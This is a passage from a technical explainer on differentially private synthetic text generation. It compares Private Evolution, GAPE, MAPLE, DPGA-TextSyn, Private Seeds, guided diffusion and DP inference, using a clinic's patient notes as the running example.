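The proofs measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the texts in one collection would have to move, in the embedding, to match the other collection. For two collections of n texts with embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, it is

W₁ = min (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y_π(i)‖,

where the minimum runs over every way π of pairing the texts. If the collections differ in size, a text can be divided between several partners.

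Suppose an embedding is a single number, and the clinic has ten notes, with seven about coughs at position 0 and three about back pain at position 10. A synthetic set with seven notes at 1 and three at 10 has a Wasserstein distance of 0.7 from the clinic's notes, because seven of the ten notes must move by 1. A set with all ten notes at 0 matches the coughs exactly but has a distance of 3, because three notes must move by 10. If back pain made up 1% of the notes, leaving it out would add only 0.1, so the distance can be small even when the synthetic set is missing a rare group.

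### Why voting reduces the distance

Lin and colleagues explain the method by following one private record and the candidate nearest to it. They assume the generator's variations lie in random directions from the candidate, at several step sizes. In an embedding with d numbers, only about 1/√d of a random step's length points towards the record, so most variations bring little or no improvement. But if the generator writes L variations at each step size, there is at least an even chance that one of them reduces the distance to 1 − (ln L)/(4d) times its previous value. The selected candidates stay in the pool, so the distance never grows and the small reductions accumulate.

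The number of rounds this takes is proportional to d. With an embedding of 768 numbers and seven variations, the proof guarantees only a 0.06% reduction in distance per successful round, so halving the distance could take about 1,100 successful rounds.

A candidate also needs enough votes to stand out from the privacy noise. Lin and colleagues assumed that every private record occurs in B identical copies, which all vote for the same candidate. Private Evolution then finds each record if B is well above √(d ln(1/δ))/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 768, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to 94 copies.

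The clinic has no identical notes, but a tight cluster of similar notes behaves much like a set of identical notes while all the candidates are still far from it, because its notes probably share a nearest candidate. The proof is best read as an explanation rather than a guarantee for real data. Lin and colleagues point out that an existing private algorithm could find exact copies much more easily.

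### A guarantee for any collection

González, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), in *Private Evolution Converges*, removed the assumption of identical copies. They proved that a modified version of Private Evolution reaches an expected Wasserstein distance of roughly d(nε)^(−1/d) for n private records. The error therefore goes to zero as n grows, whatever the records look like.

The proof divides the error in each round into three parts: the remaining distance between the variations and the records, the distortion from noise in the votes, and the loss from keeping only some of the candidates. Each round shrinks the error remaining from the starting pool by a fixed fraction but adds new error from noise and selection. A poor starting pool therefore matters most when there are few rounds, but adding rounds requires more noise for the same privacy budget.

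For text, this rate is almost useless. Halving the error requires 2^d times as many records, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as many for an embedding of only 128 numbers. Every method needs exponentially many records in the worst case, so a useful guarantee has to assume something about the data or the generator.

### Variations use only a few directions

Lin and colleagues' image experiments converged in about 20 rounds, although the embedding had 2,048 dimensions. They suggested that realistic images vary in far fewer dimensions, and that the generator searches only among such images. When they measured the variations of an image, about 150 directions accounted for most of the differences.

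Audra McMillan, Kunal Talwar and Felix Zhou repeated this measurement for text in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026). They had GPT-2 write 3,000 variations of a medical abstract and found that about 15 directions in a 768-number embedding accounted for 80% of the spread. For two newer models, the count was between 10 and 21 for Mistral (7 billion weights) and between 4 and 32 for Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), depending on how much randomness the settings allowed.

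McMillan and colleagues then proved that the error can shrink at a rate of roughly n^(−1/k), where k is the intrinsic dimension of the space that holds both the private records and the generator's variations. A space has intrinsic dimension k if 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball in it. The length of the embedding no longer appears in the rate. The table shows the effect for dimensions in the measured range and for the earlier worst case.

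| Dimension | Records needed to halve the error | Fall in error with 100 times the records |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times as many | 68% |
| 15 | 32,768 times as many | 26% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion times as many | 13% |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as many | 4% |

At k = 15, the clinic would have to go from 10,000 notes to about 330 million to halve its error. That is far fewer than in the worst case, but still far more than any clinic has. The 15 is also only a stand-in for k, because McMillan and colleagues counted straight directions around individual abstracts, while the theorem concerns the shape of the whole space.

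The theorem also requires reachability, meaning that variations of the nearest candidate have a reasonable chance of moving towards the private record. Specifically, at least a fraction 1/λ of the variations' total variance must lie in the record's direction, and at least a third of the variations must take a substantial step that way. The value of λ is d when variations spread evenly in all d directions, but it is much smaller, and the search is faster, when they concentrate on directions that lead towards private records.

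The proof's constants are too large to guide practice. With λ = 15, ε = 0.5 and 10,000 notes, the theorem requires more than 12,000 rounds of voting, while Xie and colleagues obtained useful text in ten. The proof also covers only the random drawing of winners used in the image version, not Aug-PE's ranking, which can fail even when the generator can reach every record.

### How ranking can lose a group

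McMillan and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of records that lie far apart, one with 70% of the records and the other with 30%. The synthetic set holds three texts and starts as close to those proportions as possible, with two texts in the larger group and one in the smaller. The generator writes two variants of each text, and the votes within each group split evenly.

| Group | Share of records | Synthetic texts | Variants | Votes for each variant |
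|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 70% | 2 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Smaller | 30% | 1 | 2 | 15% |

Ranking keeps the three variants with the most votes, which all belong to the larger group, so the smaller group loses its only text after one round. If paraphrasing cannot turn a text from one group into a text from the other, the loss is permanent. The example involves no noise, so a larger privacy budget would not prevent the loss.

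Drawing winners in proportion to their votes only delays the problem. While both groups survive, all three draws in a round come from the larger group with probability 0.7³, or 34%. Over ten rounds, the smaller group disappears about 92% of the time.

The smaller group loses under ranking because it has a third of the variants but only 30% of the votes, so its variants get fewer votes on average. The same can happen in a larger pool. Suppose 10% of the clinic's notes are about children, but 12% of its 8,000 candidates are. Each candidate about a child then gets 1.04 votes on average, compared with 1.28 for the others. If the votes split evenly within each group, ranking without noise would fill all 2,000 places with notes about adults.

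Real votes do not split so evenly, so some notes about children would probably survive. These would share all the votes from the real notes about children in the next round, and so rank highly. Privacy noise of 12 to 15 votes per candidate would also make a difference of a quarter of a vote almost irrelevant, so notes about children would keep roughly their share of the places by chance. Complete loss is therefore most likely when a group has few candidates and the noise is low.

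McMillan and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 2,000 points on a plane, 90% of them in one cluster and 10% in another. Ranking dropped every synthetic point near the smaller cluster almost immediately, and none reappeared. Random drawing also lost the smaller cluster, and its points did not converge properly on the larger one.

### Choosing candidates by position as well as votes

McMillan and colleagues' remedy, called GAPE (Geometrically Aware Private Evolution), changes only how the winners are chosen. It works as follows:

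1. Set aside candidates whose noisy vote count is so low that it may be only noise.
2. Pick any N of the remaining candidates as provisional winners.
3. Calculate how far the votes would have to move, in total, to reach the nearest provisional winner. Distances count only up to a third of the gap between groups.
4. Swap a provisional winner for another candidate whenever this lowers the total, and stop when no swap helps.

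In the 70/30 example, choosing three texts from the larger group leaves 30% of the votes far from any chosen text. Replacing one of the three with a text from the smaller group removes nearly all of that distance, so GAPE makes the swap. The new selection rule uses only the noisy counts from the private records, so it is post-processing. In the simulation, a simplified version kept at least one point near each cluster.

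GAPE provably keeps every sufficiently large group, but only under strict conditions. The starting pool must already contain a text fairly close to each group, so GAPE cannot discover a group that the pool lacks. The gap between groups must also be at least 200λ times the width of a group, or 3,000 times at λ = 15. Clinical topics overlap far too much to meet this condition. The minimum group size grows roughly with √n, but with the proof's full constants and λ = 15, it exceeds the size of the clinic's entire collection.

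The experiments on real text show little difference between GAPE and Aug-PE. McMillan and colleagues used GPT-2 to make 2,000 synthetic texts from about 75,000 PubMed abstracts and 10,000 from about 5 million Reddit dialogues. They measured recall, the share of private texts with a synthetic text about as close as their few nearest private neighbours. The table gives recall in percent.

| Data | Selection | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 100 |
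|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Aug-PE (ranking) | 1.05 | 1.61 | 2.88 | 2.76 | 2.81 |
| PubMed | GAPE | 1.04 | 1.48 | 2.58 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| PubMed | Random drawing | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Reddit | Aug-PE (ranking) | 22.2 | 27.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 31.1 |
| Reddit | GAPE | 23.1 | 28.1 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| Reddit | Random drawing | 14.7 | 16.8 | 20.9 | 21.6 | 20.5 |

Both GAPE and Aug-PE clearly beat random drawing. On PubMed, GAPE led only at ε = 8 and above, and only slightly. On Reddit, it led by about one percentage point at ε = 1 and below, fell slightly behind at moderate budgets, and led again at ε = 100. Aug-PE's recall on Reddit fell by more than two points when the noise almost vanished. This would fit the idea that noise masks the weakness of ranking, but a drop this small could also be due to chance.

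These results do not show whether GAPE preserves small groups in real text, because recall averages over the whole collection. The stated ε also does not cover every use of the private texts, because McMillan and colleagues set GAPE's distance scale by clustering those texts without noise. The clinic would have to estimate the scale with differential privacy or choose it from public notes.

*PE-means* (2026), which adapts Private Evolution to clustering numerical data, also revises the selection step. It first corrects the noisy counts by replacing them with the closest non-negative counts that add up to the number of records. This correction does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the number of records is public.

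### When variations cannot reach the records

A better selection rule cannot help if the generator never writes anything closer to the private records. Chien and colleagues give the example of a starting pool full of pizza reviews when the private reviews are about Japanese restaurants. Paraphrasing a pizza review many times is unlikely to produce one about sushi, but every round still uses API calls and part of the privacy budget.

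To illustrate reachability, suppose a candidate is at the origin of a plane and the private record is directly above it. If variations move only left and right, none will be closer to the record. If their vertical variance is 1% of their horizontal variance, λ is 101, so the search can succeed but may take about 50 times as many rounds as it would with equal variance in both directions.

The search can also stall when a series of variations could reach the private records. Imagine that the generator's possible texts lie along a U-shaped path, with the candidate at one tip and the private records near the other. Variations could follow the path round to the records, but the first ones would be further from the records in straight-line distance than the candidate is. The votes go to whichever text is nearest now, so the original candidate wins every round. McMillan and colleagues suggest measuring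 distance along the generator's own paths instead. It might be possible to learn this distance without using private data, but they have not tested the idea.

It is unknown how often real text causes such stalls, but some results are consistent with them. Tan and colleagues found that Private Evolution's scores hardly changed with a larger privacy budget. They suggest that nearest-neighbour votes carry too little information about the private texts. A vote among 8,000 candidates carries at most 13 bits, so ten rounds give at most 130 bits per note, even without noise. That is about enough to store 16 characters at one byte each, and the generator has to supply the rest of the note.

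This limit matters most for facts missing from the generator's training data. When Liu and colleagues tested Aug-PE on invented creatures and recent news, its texts conveyed none of the facts, even though their FID scores were reasonable (33.5 and 27.4). The synthetic collections had only 20,000 texts, a tenth as many as the originals, but size probably wasn't the main problem, because a model's predictions of the real creature texts steadily got worse as it trained on the synthetic ones.

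The method can work even when the subject is unfamiliar to the generator. Lin and colleagues used a generator trained on everyday photographs to imitate microscope images of lymph nodes. A cancer classifier trained on the synthetic images at ε = 10 was 80% accurate, compared with 91% for private fine-tuning and 50% for guessing. They argue that the generator could already produce such images, though very rarely, and that the votes made them common. An image's colours and textures can move gradually towards a target, but a detail in a text, such as the name of a drug, is either right or wrong.

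Evidence on specialised text is mixed. Ponomareva and colleagues rate Private Evolution as having low resilience to a gap between the private data and the model's training data, and private fine-tuning as having high resilience. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) reports MAUVE scores close to zero in every field it covers, and the quality of text from both methods fell at a similar rate as privacy tightened. But Aug-PE did well in Sun and colleagues' tests on EU legal documents and posts about drug side effects. For the clinic, the gap between its data and the model's training data is probably widest in local abbreviations and referral routes.

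### Consequences for rare groups

A rare group can disappear because the generator never produces text about it, because its candidates rank too low to be selected, or because it has too few votes to stand out from the noise. Only the last cause follows from differential privacy. Any differentially private method has to obscure a group of two or three patients, but it can preserve a group of several hundred.

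Lin and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the minimum cluster size. If the relevant dimension is 15 instead of 768, the minimum at ε = 1 falls from 94 records to about 13, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In practice it would be several times higher, because the noise on a single candidate's count in a ten-round run is about 12 votes. The group's notes also have to be similar enough to vote for the same candidates. Fifty patients with the same rare disease but very different symptoms might spread their votes over fifty candidates.

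*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines why synthetic tables can be less useful for some groups than for others, and proposes training a separate model for each group as a simple baseline. The clinic could do something similar by running a separate vote for each group it wants to protect, as it already does for each level of urgency. This reserves places for the group but does not give it more votes. With 300 notes about pregnant patients and a pool of 240 candidates, each candidate would get 1.25 votes on average, against noise of about 12. The synthetic notes would be about pregnant patients but would mostly reflect the generator's general knowledge, not this clinic's patients.

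Having the right number of synthetic notes about a group is therefore not enough. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) studied older private methods that did not use language models, and found that one made small groups more common in the synthetic data and another made them rarer. Classifiers trained on the data tended to lose more accuracy for small groups, or to lose it less predictably.

An overall test can easily miss such a loss. If the clinic's urgency sorter were right for 90% of the other patients but only 50% of the 300 pregnant ones, its overall accuracy would still be 88.8%. The clinic would have to set aside enough real notes from each group it cares about and test the sorter on each group separately.

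## Can a private summary of the data give the model a better start?

In Chien and colleagues' example, a first pool of pizza reviews is a poor start when the private reviews are about Japanese restaurants. The clinic could avoid this by giving the generator a description of its notes. But an accurate description can expose a patient, for instance by listing a disease that only one patient has, so the description needs differential privacy too.

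### How MAPLE works

MAPLE, which Chien and colleagues published in March 2026, makes the description a table of synthetic labels. The clinic would use it as follows:

1. Choose a schema, which is a list of attributes with fixed options. It might include urgency, main complaint, age group, type of visit and length in bands of 50 words.
2. Have a language model label every real note. This produces a table with 10,000 rows.
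3. Use a differentially private algorithm called AIM to learn the patterns in this table and produce synthetic rows. This takes 10% of the privacy budget.
4. For each synthetic row, find the ten notes with the most similar labels among 50 that patients have donated. Put these notes and their labels in a prompt, add the synthetic row, and ask the generator for a note that fits it.
5. Run two or three rounds of Aug-PE on the resulting pool with the other 90% of the budget.

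A synthetic row might read "same day, dizziness, over 65, follow-up, 150 to 200 words". The generator then has to write about an older patient with dizziness, which it might rarely do from a generic prompt.

Labelling uses no privacy budget, because each note's labels depend only on that note. Removing one patient's note therefore removes one row from the table and leaves the others unchanged. Only AIM and the votes draw information from the private notes, so the total privacy loss is the sum of their losses. The noise in each vote is proportional to the inverse square root of the voting budget, measured as ρ, so giving AIM a tenth of the total budget increases that noise by only about 5%.

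### How AIM builds the table

A schema with nine attributes and ten options each allows a billion different rows, far too many to count separately. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, solve this by measuring only small groups of columns. The algorithm starts with a rough statistical model of the table and improves it by repeating three steps:

1. Choose a group of columns that the model currently gets wrong, such as complaint and age group. The choice is partly random, with worse errors more likely to be chosen, because always picking the worst one could reveal something about a record.
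2. Count the real notes in each combination of those columns and add Gaussian noise.
3. Refit the model to all the noisy counts so far.

Each repetition adds ε₁²/8 + 1/(2σ²) to ρ, where ε₁ controls the randomness of the choice and σ sets the amount of noise added to the counts. The user doesn't have to set the number of repetitions in advance. AIM needs no GPU. *PRISMA* (2026), which applies AIM to data from cars, cites a benchmark of private table generators in which AIM performed best.

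A tenth of the privacy budget gives little detail about a small clinic's notes. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, AIM's share is ρ ≈ 0.002. If AIM split that evenly across 20 measurements, each count would have noise of about 69 notes. A complaint that occurs in 1,000 notes would be easy to distinguish from the noise, but one that occurs in 30 would not. MAPLE can therefore improve the start for common kinds of notes, but it can do little for rare ones.

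A language model could also learn to write the rows through private fine-tuning. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, compared this with AIM and found that AIM's rows matched the real distribution much more closely. They suggest that fine-tuning wastes privacy budget on things that need no protection, such as the punctuation of the table format.

### What the better start achieves

Chien and colleagues tested MAPLE on 28,846 abstracts from bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints, with the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as the generator. Their schema had nine attributes, including research area, organism studied and word count. The most informative comparison is with a version of Aug-PE that also had donated abstracts in its first prompts, but no table. At ε = 1, the stricter privacy budget, MAPLE's text had a MAUVE score of 0.68, compared with 0.49 for this version of Aug-PE. At ε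 = 4, the scores were 0.74 and 0.57, so MAPLE did better at ε = 1 than Aug-PE did at ε = 4.

MAPLE used two rounds of voting at ε = 1 and three at ε = 4, while ordinary Aug-PE used eight and nine. Fewer rounds also mean less noise in each. At ε = 1, MAPLE's votes have about half as much noise as Aug-PE's, even though AIM uses part of the privacy budget.

Chien and colleagues estimate that MAPLE makes three to four times fewer API calls. It saves proportionally less money, because the donated examples can add more than 3,000 tokens to each of the first prompts. Suppose the clinic wants 2,000 notes from a first pool of 8,000. At the GPT-6 Luna prices and call lengths assumed earlier, two rounds of MAPLE with 3,000 added tokens of examples would cost about $5, compared with about $10 for eight rounds of Aug-PE.

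In tests without noise, adding just the table or just the examples to the first prompts gave only a small improvement over Aug-PE. This may be because the labels give the generator its topics, while the examples show how such texts are written. Voting is still necessary, since a first pool made with both the table and the examples but no voting scored lower than ordinary Aug-PE did after its rounds.

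A test on IMDB film reviews shows that the first pool can be poor even when the generator knows the subject well. The pool from Aug-PE's generic prompt had a MAUVE score of only 0.01, partly because the reviews were all about the same length. MAPLE raised the score to 0.10, which is still low. The test stopped before any voting, so it doesn't show how much of MAPLE's advantage would remain at the end.

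The bioRxiv MAUVE scores may be inflated. Chien and colleagues computed them with the embedding model sentence-t5. Hu and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same people, list sentence-t5 among the relatively weak models that can inflate MAUVE and hide differences in quality. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that the synthetic abstracts closely resemble the real ones. MAPLE also beat Aug-PE on every downstream task, so its lead doesn't depend on MAUVE alone.

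The table also helps organisations that can fine-tune a model. Hu and colleagues privately fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights to write abstracts from rows of labels. Its abstracts matched the intended mix of labels better than those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model prompted with the labels. Their complete method also clearly beat Aug-PE on bioRxiv and on about 240,000 clinical texts. A private table is therefore no reason to choose an API over fine-tuning when both are available.

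### Who writes the schema and the examples?

The researchers who wrote the schemas knew the material. The schema for biology abstracts lists zebrafish and fruit flies among the organisms, and the schema for paper reviews includes the conference's own research areas and ratings. Doctors at the clinic could probably write a good schema in an afternoon, but an organisation that can't read its records would have to guess which options to include. As with Aug-PE's keywords, the options must not come from real notes.

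Even a crude schema seems to help. In tests without noise, MAPLE reached its best MAUVE score after two rounds when it used all nine attributes and after four when it used only two. Aug-PE took eight rounds. The clinic may already have some suitable labels, such as age and billing code, in its records system.

Using the 50 donated texts requires a stronger assumption. Chien and colleagues took them from a held-out part of the same collection, so the texts matched the private abstracts in format, vocabulary and style. But patients who volunteer their notes may differ from those who don't. Chien and colleagues expect small differences to do little harm if the format, vocabulary and style stay the same, but they haven't tested this.

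The privacy guarantee doesn't cover donated notes. With 8,000 first prompts and ten examples in each, the clinic would send each donated note to the API provider about 1,600 times. The generator might also copy phrases from the notes into the published dataset. Patients would have to agree to both. Staff could instead write 50 notes about fictional patients. These would show the generator the clinic's abbreviations and referral routes without exposing anyone, as long as staff didn't base them on patients they remember.

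### Would a local labeller do?

In the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read every private record to label it. A clinic that copied this set-up would send all 10,000 notes to Google, which is what it wanted to avoid. Chien and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume that a real data holder would run the labeller on its own machines, but they didn't test MAPLE that way.

The best evidence that a local labeller would be good enough comes from Hu and colleagues, who use the same kind of table. Their method still beat its competitors when Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download, replaced Gemini as the labeller. Qwen2.5-32B takes up 64 GB at 2 bytes per weight, but a version compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 16 GB and fits on a good desktop graphics card. At five seconds per note, it would label the clinic's notes in about 14 hours.

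Hu and colleagues also report a labelling error of only about 0.01, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. They had Gemini label the abstracts five times and compared each result with the average of all five. This shows that the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong, because Gemini could misread the same abbreviation every time. The clinic should have a doctor check a few hundred labels, which uses no privacy budget as long as the results stay inside the clinic and don't influence what it publishes.

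Chien and colleagues also used the private data in a way that the stated ε does not account for. To choose the number of rounds, they first ran MAPLE and Aug-PE without noise to find the round at which each method's MAUVE score peaked, then tested similar numbers of rounds with noise. The comparison is fair because they did this for both methods. A clinic that did the same would weaken its privacy guarantee, so it should choose two or three rounds before it starts.

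### Other ways to inform the generator

*DPGA-TextSyn* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2025), *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) and *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) give the generator different kinds of information about the private records. The table lists what each method adds noise to and what it needs from the generator.

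| Method | Where the noise goes | Access to the generator | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | table of labels, votes | text only | synthetic labels, donated texts |
| DPGA-TextSyn | counts of labels, lengths and keywords, votes | text only | lengths and keywords chosen from noisy counts |
| Private Seeds | choice between summaries of the same record | text only | summaries of real records |
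| Guided diffusion | centres of groups of embeddings | token probabilities and control over each step | noisy centres |

**DPGA-TextSyn** publishes three noisy counts: how many records have each label, how many fall into each length band, and how many are closest to each keyword. GPT-4 suggests the keywords without seeing the records. The method needs no donated texts and no labelling by a language model. The counts shape the first prompts, and rounds of voting follow as in Aug-PE. Sun, Tian and colleagues use half the privacy budget on these counts and on finding the range of lengths, compared with a tenth in MAPLE.

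The method also changes the search. A candidate can't win if it is too similar to one that has already won, and some new candidates combine two winners instead of varying one. With GPT-3.5 at ε = 1, the resulting text gave 44.5% accuracy in predicting a paper review's research area, compared with 41.9% for Aug-PE. Next-word accuracy on PubMed abstracts was 33.6%, compared with 32.4%. With the settings described in the paper, the method makes about a third more API calls than Aug-PE.

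Text length mattered more than subject. Removing the length counts lowered accuracy on PubMed by 1.5 points, more than the whole advantage over Aug-PE, while removing the keywords lowered it by only 0.2. MAPLE's schema also includes length, but its published tests don't separate the effect of length from that of the other eight attributes. The clinic could therefore first try a private count of note lengths, which needs neither a labeller nor donated notes.

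The published version has two privacy problems. It uses an embedding model hosted by OpenAI, so the private records leave the data holder's machines, although a local embedding model would fix this. It also uses a noisy average over the private records to set the similarity limit, but the stated total privacy loss doesn't include the loss from that average.

**Private Seeds** starts from the private records. For each selected record, a local model removes obvious identifiers and writes five short summaries. The method scores each summary by its similarity to the record, adds noise to the scores, and keeps the summary with the highest noisy score. A language model expands this summary into a new text. Filters then remove texts that are too close to a private record or too predictable.

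The privacy proof covers only the choice between the five summaries. All five describe the same patient, so the chosen one does too, however much noise the method adds. If the patient's note were not in the data, none of the five would exist. The final dataset therefore doesn't satisfy differential privacy at the stated ε. Sun and colleagues left such one-to-one rewriting out of their SynBench comparison because, they note, it either breaks the guarantee or requires local differential privacy, in which each record gets its own noise before anyone combines it with others.

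The size of the noise suggests the same problem. The similarity scores range from 0 to 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8 at ε = 1, so the choice is almost random. Yet with GPT-2 as the generator, next-word accuracy was about 36% at ε = 1, 2 and 4, and also without noise. The information about the private records reaches the output through the summaries, which have no noise added to them.

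Ma and Rajtmajer also ran membership inference attacks, and many did little better than chance. This is useful evidence, but only about the attacks they tried. They also note that someone might piece together a person's profile from many synthetic texts. Using the records directly doesn't guarantee better text either. On 8,948 Reddit posts about financial hardship, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator and ε = 1, Private Seeds had a next-word accuracy of 24.6%, compared with 32.3% for Aug-PE.

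**Guided diffusion** summarises the records with a differentially private clustering algorithm, which groups their embeddings and releases a noisy centre for each group. The generator then writes texts whose embeddings lie close to these centres. No further step reads the private records, so the clinic could generate as many texts as it liked.

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, which makes it hard to steer a whole text towards a point. Pang and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step, their method draws several complete versions from the model's token probabilities and keeps the one closest to the centre. It then blanks out the words that do least to bring the text close to the centre, along with those to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and repeats the process.

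The clinic can't do this through its text-only account. It would have to run the model itself, and the experiments used eight data-centre GPUs. EPSVec, a method tested in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), requires even deeper access. It condenses the private records into a noisy vector and adds that vector to the model's internal activations as the model generates each token.

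Pang and colleagues tested all the methods on the same diffusion model and generated 2,000 texts with each method at ε = 1. The table shows next-word accuracy on PubMed abstracts for two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The last two rows show the GPT-3.5 results that Xie and colleagues obtained on the same task in 2024.

| Method | Generator | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion | LLaDA / Dream | 32.7 / 32.9 |
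| Private fine-tuning with LoRA | LLaDA / Dream | 25.5 / 25.2 |
| Private Evolution, four rounds | LLaDA / Dream | 22.2 / 20.5 |
| Aug-PE | GPT-3.5 | 32.4 |
| Generic prompts, no private data | GPT-3.5 | 31.9 |

With the same generator, guided diffusion performs much better than Private Evolution, and it took 2.7 hours to generate a set of paper reviews, compared with 12.2 hours for Private Evolution. But Private Evolution is meant for strong commercial models, and with GPT-3.5 it scores within half a point of guided diffusion. GPT-3.5 does nearly as well without any private data, so this task is a poor test of the value of a private summary.

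Pang and colleagues also tested reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 conference, which none of the models could have seen in training. They trained a classifier on synthetic reviews to predict the real reviews' scores and measured its macro-F1, which gives each possible score equal weight. With LLaDA, guided diffusion reached 24.9, private fine-tuning 20.1, and Private Evolution 13.3. With Dream, private fine-tuning did slightly better than guided diffusion, 29.2 to 28.7. They haven't compared guided diffusion with MAPLE, or with Private Evolution using a current commercial model, which is the choice the clinic would face if it could afford the GPUs.

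## What more is possible when the model also returns token probabilities?

If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own machine, it can put real notes in the prompts without sending them to anyone. The model can then imitate the clinic's abbreviations and mix of complaints, which the generator in Private Evolution has no access to. DP inference uses real notes in the prompts while limiting how much any one note can affect the output.

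### Writing one token from many notes

The clinic would divide its notes into batches, for example of 250, and write synthetic notes from each batch as follows:

1. Build 250 prompts, each containing one real note and a request for a similar one.
2. Run the model on all the prompts. For each prompt, it returns a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary.
3. Combine the 250 lists of scores so that no single note matters much, and choose one token.
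4. Add that token to the end of all 250 prompts and go back to step 2, until the model produces the marker that ends a text.

After "The patient reports", the model will give "pain" a high score with many of the prompts. It may give the name of a rare disease a high score with only one prompt, and the scores from the other 249 will outweigh it.

Tang, Shin and colleagues (2023) introduced the earliest version for synthetic text in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation*. They averaged the token probabilities across prompts, added noise, and chose the token with the highest noisy average. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) showed in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* that the added noise is unnecessary, because language models already choose tokens at random.

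### Why ordinary sampling is already private

A language model normally turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives token y a probability proportional to exp(z_y/τ). Here z_y is the token's score and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more random. Amin and colleagues keep this step but first clip and average the scores:

clip(z)_y = max(−c, z_y − max(z) + c)

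z̄ = (1/s) · (sum of the clipped scores from all prompts in the batch)

Clipping shifts each prompt's scores so that the highest equals c, then raises any score below −c to −c. The shift alone doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The divisor s is the expected batch size, which stays fixed even if a batch has a few more or fewer notes.

The privacy proof follows one extra note through the calculation:

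1. The note's clipped scores lie between −c and c, so it changes each average by at most c/s.
2. It therefore changes exp(z̄_y/τ) by a factor of at most e^(c/(sτ)).
3. To get a probability, softmax divides this number by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. That sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(c/(sτ)).
4. The token's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2c/(sτ)).

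This is the definition of differential privacy with ε = 2c/(sτ) and δ = 0. The sampling is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard method that chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(εu/(2Δ)), where u is the option's score and Δ is the most that one record can change any score. Here u is z̄_y and Δ is c/s.

Amin and colleagues got good text with c = 10, s = 250 and τ = 2. These values give ε = 0.04 per token, so adding or removing one note changes any token's probability by at most about 4%.

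They calculate that adding Gaussian noise to the averaged probabilities would require a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.53 for comparable privacy, depending on the method of analysis, which is very large for numbers between 0 and 1. Even at 0.2, fewer than 1% of 30-token passages would contain no wrong tokens. Noise damages the text so much more because it protects the whole list of probabilities, although the clinic publishes only the chosen token.

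### Why longer texts cost more

The model uses the real notes again for every token, so the privacy loss grows with the length of the text. Each token adds ε²/8, or ½(c/(sτ))², to ρ, where ε is the per-token privacy loss. With the values above, this is 0.0002 per token. At δ = 0.00001, the total ε is 1.4 for a 200-token note and 3.2 for a 1,000-token note.

Writing from many batches doesn't add to the privacy loss, because each real note belongs to only one batch. A note's batch must depend only on the note itself, or removing one note could move others into different batches. The clinic can ensure this by using a hash, a fixed number computed from the note alone, to choose each note's batch.

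The table applies the formula to the clinic's 10,000 notes, with c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 0.00001. It counts only complete synthetic notes of 200 tokens.

| Real notes per batch | Batches | Tokens per batch, ε = 1 | Synthetic notes in total, ε = 1 | Synthetic notes in total, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 156 | 7 | 0 | 312 |
| 250 | 40 | 104 | 0 | 1,520 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,666 | 80 | 6,200 |

Doubling the batch size lets the model generate four times as many tokens from each batch but halves the number of batches, so the total output doubles. Computation quadruples because each token also needs twice as many predictions. Larger batches may make the text more generic, since each token has to suit more notes.

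Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 private records yield about 25 texts of 200 tokens at ε = 10. The first row of the table works out to a similar rate, 31 texts per 1,000 records. By their estimate, the clinic would get about 250 synthetic notes, far fewer than the few thousand it wants.

Raising the temperature also reduces the privacy loss, but it makes nonsense tokens more likely. Amin and colleagues found that the text became incoherent at τ = 2.25, so at that temperature they allowed only the 1,024 tokens that had the highest probabilities when the model saw no private text.

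### From a dozen examples to thousands

Tang and colleagues drew a new random sample of private records for every token. This reduces the privacy loss, because any given record is rarely in the sample, but the model has to process a new set of prompts each time, which they call the main weakness of their method. They tested sets of up to 12 synthetic examples, meant to be put in a prompt to show a model how to do a task.

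A few examples can still help. Without examples, GPT-3 Babbage, a small early model, was 35.4% accurate at sorting questions by the type of answer they need. Its accuracy rose to 50.7% with four differentially private synthetic examples at ε = 1, and to 45.7% with four examples written from an instruction alone, without private data.

The private data mattered less with a stronger model. On a topic-classification task, Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model tested, scored 90.4% with examples it wrote from an instruction alone and 87.2% with differentially private examples at ε = 4.

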